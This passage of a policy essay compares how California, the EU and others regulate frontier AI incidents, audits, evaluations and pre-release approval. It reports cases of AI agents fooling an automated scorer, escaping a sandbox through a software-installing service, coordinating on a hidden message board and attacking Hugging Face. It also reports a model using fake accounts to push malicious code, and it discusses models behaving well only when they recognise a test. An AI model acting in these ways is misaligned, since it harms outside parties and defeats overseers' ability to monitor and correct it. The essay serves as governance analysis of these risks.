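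OpenAI could reply that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and that the episode didn't "materially" increase the risk of a catastrophe. Neither reply is absurd, but the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls, and hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on another company seem like good evidence of increased risk. The investigators published their findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow couldn't have relied on them. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle how the fourth clause applies to this incident.

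Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, since he is running for Congress partly on his record on AI, but the text of the vetoed bill supports him. Even if no one had died, it would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. Newsom and the legislature settled on the narrower definition a year later. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

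### The same incident under the AI Act

The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. But a developer has to report such an incident only if the Act applies, and lawyers disagree about whether it applied to OpenAI's test.

Two provisions of the Act exclude work that precedes release. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is marketed or put into service, but not tests "in real-world conditions". After the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the Act applies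 to such incidents. A German summary, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, relays both sides. Experts think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official argues that it can when a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act's scope.

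The official's reading has some appeal, because it would be strange for an exemption meant for laboratories to protect an attack on an outside company. But the Act defines testing in real-world conditions as something a developer sets out to do to gather data, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. And if the Act starts to apply only when an agent escapes, duties that might have prevented the escape, such as assessing and reducing risks, didn't apply when OpenAI needed to carry them out. The official's reading would therefore help the Commission punish a failure to report an escape more than it would help prevent one.

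The two models also raise different questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and that a developer's duties apply throughout that lifecycle, including before release. The main cause, however, was the internal model, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

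Pistillo offers a way to bring such a model under the Act. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says that a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An agent is such a system because it combines a model with tools and permissions, and supplying a system for the developer's own use can count as putting it into service. If OpenAI's staff were already using the internal model for their daily work, the Act might have applied to it from that point, and any later test would not have taken place "prior to" service.

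This argument depends on facts about OpenAI's internal use, and it has two legal weaknesses. First, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. Second, recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, as Pistillo notes in another context. That would help OpenAI, because the exclusion of pre-market research is in an article, while the rule about integrated models is in a recital. Pistillo replies that excluding internal general-purpose models would distort enforcement, because the Act would then apply to weaker models inside a company's systems but not to the strongest ones.

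A developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means small quantities under controlled conditions and product research includes scaling up for production. By this standard, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably be scientific. Testing how well a company's strongest models can hack looks more like product research, and a test that reaches another company's servers isn't under controlled conditions. But he concedes that the comparison has limits, since some pure science, such as particle physics at CERN, takes place on a vast scale.

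Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, agrees that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. That advice seems sound, but no court has decided the question. The Commission may also be reluctant to choose such an uncertain case for its first penalty, since losing would confirm the gap in the Act's coverage.

### Military and national-security exemptions

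The exemptions for governments are less ambiguous. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. A system that picks bombing targets is therefore exempt, but the Act could apply if a police force later used the same system to fight ordinary crime. The EU had limited room to go further, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

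SB 53 has two exclusions for the federal government. Lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and the statute doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A contract that required secrecy about a military test might therefore release the developer from reporting an accident during that test. States can't supervise the Pentagon, so some exclusion was probably unavoidable. But these laws put the fewest duties on the public authority whose uses of AI are the most dangerous. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have particular reasons to want AI agents that can break into computers.

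### The pacing problem

Some of these gaps were deliberate, while others exist because the technology changed as legislators were writing the laws. This tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it is called the pacing problem. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who has advised the British government, told Big Think that anyone trying to regulate large language models is "barking up the wrong tree", because the technology will have changed before the rules are in place.

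David Collingridge described a deeper version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Builders put asbestos into homes and schools for decades before governments banned it, and owners are still paying to remove it. Faster legislation doesn't solve this dilemma, because a parliament that acts early has to guess what the harm will be. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that they could reverse.

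SB 1047 faced the first half of the dilemma. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject it, calling the dangers it addressed "hypothetical", and they largely were in 2024. Two years later the evidence for them is much better, but companies and investors have committed far more money to the technology.

EU governments began discussing how the AI Act should deal with general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out, although the Act is often cited as an example of the pacing problem. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not address models with thousands of possible uses. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned about this gap in a consultation that August. Governments discussed it from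 November 2021 and agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

Uuk is defending a campaign he took part in, but his dates suggest that legislators knew about the problem more than two years before they agreed on a solution. So ignorance explains only part of the delay. The rest came from the ordinary work of getting 27 governments and a parliament to agree, and from a lack of urgency until ChatGPT made the issue impossible to ignore.

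### Measuring the lag

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 1,930 days later. One measure of AI progress to compare with this delay is METR's estimate of the "time horizon" of the best AI models. This is the length of task they can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Over the long run, it has doubled about every 196 days.

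| From | To | Days | Doublings at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | about 1,930 | 9.8 |
| Agreement on the AI Act's final version, December 2023 | Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | about 970 | 4.9 |
| SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53 in effect, January 2026 | about 460 | 2.3 |
| AI Act proposed, April 2021 | First delayed high-risk duties, December 2027 | about 2,420 | 12.3 (if the trend holds) |

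Nearly ten doublings is a factor of about 900. If the best model at the start could do one-minute tasks, the best model at the end could do 15-hour tasks. But METR has also described the doubling time as roughly seven months, a figure that Pistillo quotes. That rate gives about nine doublings, or a factor of just over 500. METR estimates that doubling since 2024 has been considerably faster than either rate.

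The calculation shows that anyone drafting a law in 2021 had to write for machines very different from those officials would supervise, but not that the law was 900 times out of date. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, a 50% success rate is too unreliable for many jobs, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the starting and ending dates. The general-purpose rules didn't exist in 2021, the bans applied from February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. Counting from the political agreement halves the number of doublings.

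Provisions also age at very different speeds. A ban on social scoring doesn't become outdated as models improve, but a compute threshold does, and so does a definition of a reportable incident written with deaths and injuries in mind rather than swarms of agents. The lag matters most where a rule depends on a detailed description of what AI systems can do.

The EU has since further delayed its duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to make human oversight possible. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in late July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. The main official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date, and the European Commission's *Commission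 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced their enforcement a few days after the amendments took effect.

For some systems the postponement could be permanent. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explained before the amendments passed that the high-risk rules aren't retroactive. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring system marketed before December 2027, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless the company substantially alters it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to market their riskiest systems early. That incentive is limited because most AI products need frequent changes to stay competitive, and some of those changes will be substantial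 enough to bring them under the law.

### Ways of keeping the law up to date

One remedy is to let officials change the details without a new statute. The Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold and add other indicators to reflect the state of the art, which could take months instead of years. But the EU treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, a limit that resembles the essentiality principle in Nemitz's argument. So the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but abolishing the exemption for testing would take another vote by Parliament and the member states' governments. That is slower, but it leaves the decision to people whom voters can remove.

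A review clause in California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The clause is weaker than this suggests, because legislators may ignore the recommendations and the review doesn't include "critical safety incident", the definition that mattered in July. Legislators can still change that definition, but the yearly review won't necessarily prompt them to do it.

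The EU has also moved detail into a code of practice. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the code for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act until technical standards exist. The drafters could address risks that the 2021 proposal had ignored, such as the ability to automate AI research, which Pistillo notes is listed in the code as a source of systemic risk. Drafters can also revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute. Signing is voluntary, though, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta hadn't signed. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, and the code can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover.

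Frequent revision can also make rules harder to follow. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for permanent experimentation and argues that this makes it less stable. Stability was one of Fuller's conditions for law that people can follow. A company might spend two years designing a product to satisfy one version of a code, then find a different version in force when it finishes. Frequent revision is probably still worthwhile for frontier models, since developers change them every few months, but the objection is stronger for hospitals and small firms.

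Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more radical proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to act as regulators. Every AI developer would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and compete to achieve the outcome at the lowest cost, which would give them a reason to invest in better inspection methods. They could also pay engineers more than a civil service can. The government would check the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that failed.

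The scheme could plausibly keep up with technology better than a parliament does, but developers would choose and pay their own supervisors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that turned out to be nearly worthless. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, which is feasible for common harms such as car accidents or wrongly refused loans but much harder for catastrophes that have never happened. If a private regulator's clients went five years without causing a disaster, the government would find it difficult to tell whether the regulator was excellent or lucky.

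Legislators can also avoid the need for updates by writing broad duties that don't mention the technology. Jennings recommends general principles of this kind on legal responsibility and openness about training data. California's Civil Code has had an example since 1872. It defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything that is injurious to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. The definition has no compute threshold, revenue test or exemption for unreleased models, and the state's Attorney General is relying on it against OpenAI.

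A statute this broad leaves the hard decisions to judges rather than legislators, and judges make them after the conduct has begun. It doesn't tell a developer how to build a sandbox or how many agents it may run at once. Litigation can also be slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, claiming that the paint in old houses was a public nuisance. Other Californian cities and counties joined the case, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A court can order a defendant to stop sooner if the danger is urgent, but the state first has to persuade a judge that the danger is real, and most of the evidence about what an unreleased model can do is on the developer's computers.

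## How supervisors find out what developers are doing

A developer can read every transcript its agents produce, whereas a public authority starts with little more than what the developer has published. Every regulator faces a similar gap, but a food inspector can visit a slaughterhouse, and an environmental agency can take water samples downstream of a factory. When a model stays inside the company, regulators have nothing outside it to sample.

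Authorities can learn more about what developers are doing by making them report on themselves, demanding documents, sending in outsiders or listening to employees. Self-reporting is the cheapest method, and American state laws rely on it most.

### Reports that developers write about themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects a model's weights from theft and how it would respond to an incident. The state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company chooses most of the content, and it may black out trade secrets and security details as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. Readers also have to rely on the company's word that it did what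 it planned.

Developers that sign the European code of practice give the AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model, but they publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Officials therefore see more than they would in California, but journalists and academics may see less.

Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in California and to the AI Office in the EU. Developers can only report incidents they notice, and California gives them 15 days from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one. OpenAI took eleven days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link it to its agents. Californian officials keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders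 from checking whether officials acted on a report.

To encourage candour about near misses, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The aviation regulator also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. SB 53 has no similar waiver, so a developer that is unsure whether it must report an incident has little to gain by doing so.

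Developers sometimes volunteer information. Commission officials said in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' break-ins before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers, which presumably gave both companies a reason to be on good terms with it. However, the AI Office later found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' reporting.

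California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are more promising for models that a company never releases. The summaries also go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and could in principle have covered the internal model that did most of the damage in July. But they summarise the developer's own assessment, so they include only the risks its assessors know about. If the people writing the summary knew as little about the agents' message board as the leaders of OpenAI's security response did in early July, they could have sent the state an honest report that left out the most important fact.

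### Information requests and model evaluations

Officials can use a formal request to ask a company questions it would rather avoid. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission this power over developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August 2026 and describes two sets. One set covered security, external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv, which described them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* as the first enforcement step under the Act.

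Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office, gives the date as 24 August and adds, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. The same article treats requests about general-purpose models as binding, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing one. The letters' title therefore leaves some doubt about how much pressure the Commission meant to apply.

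Even a binding request works only if officials know what to ask. In June, few people outside OpenAI would have thought to ask a developer whether its agents had been leaving one another messages, though anyone could ask after the reports of 26 August.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't good enough, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable right to test a model.

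These powers would let officials check a developer's claims instead of only reading them. Using them is likely to be slow, though, because officials first have to establish that they need an evaluation, negotiate technical access and design tests. Meanwhile, developers replace their models every few months. It is also still in dispute whether the Act applies to a model that a company keeps for itself. If it doesn't, the Commission has no right to evaluate that model under Article 92.

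### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois will delegate much of the checking to private auditors from 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's published framework with its internal records, which ordinary readers cannot do. But the developer hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. Credit-rating agencies faced the same risk before 2008.

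In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator that changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The economists reported in 2013 that auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less.

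Illinois could copy most of this by collecting fees from developers and choosing the auditors itself. Checking an audit will be harder, because there is no standard procedure for measuring whether an AI model might escape its developer's control, as there is for measuring smoke from a chimney. Few organisations can measure this at all, so even with random assignment the state may be choosing among a handful of firms that all hope for future work from the same developers.

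California has tried to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, provides for a state register of auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register can help remove dishonest auditors, but the rest may still depend financially on their clients. SB 813, from the same year, provides for state-approved private organisations that check whether AI systems are safe. Its first version offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

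The law must also say what an auditor may see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that New York City's rules on hiring software leave auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and reach different verdicts on the same system.

### New York City's Local Law 144

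New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI disclosure laws with several years of results. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

About four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. Their searches and a follow-up survey found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

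The data can't show whether most employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such software, might think the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it came largely from lists of employers that hire Cornell University's students.

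The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. American regulators usually become concerned when one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. Nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that threshold. Yet people in the auditing industry said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a biased result, but publishing one can invite a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that company lawyers may think it safer not to publish.

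The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

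The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations on its own. Timko and Schmidt work for a company that sells audits under the law, so they have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement. Still, an agency that waits for complaints will probably not find many violations when applicants can't tell whether the law covers them.

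Frontier laws avoid part of this problem because they define which developers are covered by computing power and revenue, which leave less room for argument than a word like "substantially". OpenAI, for example, is clearly a large frontier developer. But incident reports have a similar weakness. If a developer sends California no reports for a year, officials can't easily tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed an incident, or the company's lawyers decided that an event didn't qualify.

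### When a model recognises the test

A supervisor who can test a model directly doesn't have to rely on what the developer chooses to report, but the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers cheated emissions tests this way, by programming diesel cars to detect the test and pollute less until it was over. An AI model can end up doing this without anyone intending it, because training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, and that behaviour may not carry over to other situations.

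Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of its real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in about 1 per cent of their runs and underestimate the problem tenfold. Repeating the same tests would reduce random error but would not correct the underestimate.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts during an evaluation to push a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The newer models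 are probably safer in use if training improved their behaviour, but they may be no safer if they behaved better because they recognised the evaluation.

Supervisors learn more from bad test results than from good ones, because an agent that attacks an outsider during a test has shown that it can, while good behaviour may only be caution. Testers can make their tests more realistic or study a model's internal computations for signs that it recognises a test. They can also examine logs from real use, which the model has less reason to treat as a test. The developer alone holds most of those logs, so supervisors need access to the company's records as well as its models.

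### Employees and embedded evaluators

Employees can alert an authority to problems that its officials wouldn't have thought to ask about. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The AI Office has its own confidential whistleblower tool. New York's Attorney General has encouraged AI workers to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

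The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained the software-installing service that OpenAI's agents abused might not qualify. Contractors, who do much of the industry's testing, are not covered. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but it helps less when it is unclear whether the company broke a law, as with the Hugging Face attack. Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares.

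Embedded evaluators would have similar access, but their careers would not depend on the company. Mondaq reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third parties verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to embed such evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

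The inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt suggests what evaluators working inside an AI company could achieve. They needed only six days at OpenAI to correct the company's account of its agents' motive. But they arrived after the attack, and evaluators who were there all year might have heard about the message board in May.

The United States has long used a stricter version of this for nuclear power. Its regulator posts at least two resident inspectors to every operating plant and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff. The inspectors work for the regulator, and the plant's owner can't remove them. An evaluator placed at an AI company under a voluntary pledge has no such protection. Whether these evaluators are useful will depend on who pays them, which systems they can open and whether they may go to a public authority without the company's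 permission.

### Who does the supervising

Supervisors also need staff who can understand all this material. When the AI Office opened in 2024, the Commission planned to employ about 100 people there, 20 of them existing officials and the rest national experts and contract staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. The Office announced 38 more posts in July 2026. OpenAI alone has thousands of employees, and the Office's staff also write guidelines and handle copyright. To bring in some of the expertise the Office lacks, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as loss of control. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing.

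Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the UK's AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI has tested many frontier models before their release, but it can't compel a developer to do anything. The American centre now called CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the federal standards agency, and has tested models under voluntary agreements.

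In November 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. Because the unit is part of a law-enforcement office, it should be better at building a court case than at testing a model.

| Body | Power over developers | Staff and money | Main expertise |
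|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale | About 100 staff planned in 2024; 38 more announced in 2026 | Law and policy, with a growing technical team |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | None; developers choose to cooperate | About £66 million a year in 2025, by its own account | Testing frontier models |
| CAISSI (United States) | Tests by voluntary agreement | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Standards and testing |
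| ASSET Unit (New York) | Leads enforcement of the RAISE Act from January 2027 | No figures in Crowell & Moring's summary of the announcement | Investigation and litigation |

These figures come from different years and measure different things, but the gap between the British and American budgets is too large for that to explain. The bodies could make up for one another's weaknesses. Mondaq reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has said the EU will work with partners such as Britain and Canada on evaluating models. If British testers found a dangerous flaw in a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could order the developer to fix it. The British government currently has no AI law that lets it do this.

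### Voluntary access and Claude Mythos 5.1

Such cooperation requires testers to have access to the models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although similar American organisations did get access.

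It isn't clear how free Anthropic's choice was. The company said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations". Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. But an American official described the request as the policy for every new frontier model, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* suggests that Anthropic had already been following it with Mythos 5.1.

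AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his institute had no access to the model. He said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. That is a fair defence of the institute's record, but the missing access shows that Britain's ability to inspect a model depends on a foreign company's goodwill and perhaps a foreign government's permission. The models they withhold may well be the ones most worth testing. American officials do have a reasonable security argument for looking first at a model that can break into computers, and delaying Britain's access by a few weeks would do less harm than denying it permanently.

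Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed giving AISI a basis in statute, alongside a new independent oversight body. Mondaq notes that OpenAI also wants the institute to have a central role in any new British regime. A statute could make testing compulsory for models on the British market, and most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. But the law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers, and it couldn't force the White House to let an American company hand over a model.

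## Requiring permission before a system is released

Under prior approval, the developer has to justify releasing a system, instead of an inspector having to find a reason to stop it. The developer submits evidence such as test results, known weaknesses and intended uses. The authority reviews this, asks for more if it isn't satisfied, and may run its own tests. It then grants a permit, perhaps with conditions, or refuses. Releasing the system without a permit is illegal even if the system turns out to be harmless.

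Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. Uncertainty leads to release if officials must prove danger, but to delay if developers must prove safety. Delay can also harm people, such as patients whose hospital is waiting for a better diagnostic model.

Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws require a permit for a frontier model. China comes closer to requiring one, because since 2023 companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024, so reviewing models before release is feasible. But much of the Chinese assessment concerns whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, and a democratic government could also misuse the power to block a model's release.

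### Safety cases

The value of a permit depends on the evidence behind it. Developers can organise that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Unlike a checklist, it requires the developer to explain why its tests are sufficient, and a reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

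*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could make that an advanced model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't try even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its models are unable to hack after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The last two arguments are hard to support when a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

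That leaves safeguards, which OpenAI might have relied on if it had needed a safety case for its July test. To support the main claim that the agents couldn't harm outsiders, it might have argued that they had no route to the internet, that monitoring would catch any agent that found one, and that staff could then stop the agents in time. But the agents did have a route, through the service for installing software, and no internal alert led OpenAI to the attack until 19 July. A reviewer would have had good reason to examine that service, since it was the agents' only intended link to the outside. But OpenAI's own security staff had rebuilt it without noticing the message board, so a reviewer might have missed the problem too.

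Reviewers also have to watch for safeguards that fail together. If agents escape in one test out of 100 and monitoring fails in one test out of ten, undetected escapes will happen in one test out of 1,000 only if the two failures are independent. The rate could be higher, because an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding.

Companies can also write safety cases to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

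### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

The strongest evidence that regulation can keep dangerous technology manageable comes from industries where it seems to have done so. An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA can demand engineering analyses and test flights, order changes, and ground every aircraft of a type it has already approved. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that air passengers worldwide faced a 1 in 350,000 risk of death per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. Certification doesn't account for all of this decline, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved, and investigators learned from crashes that had killed thousands of people.

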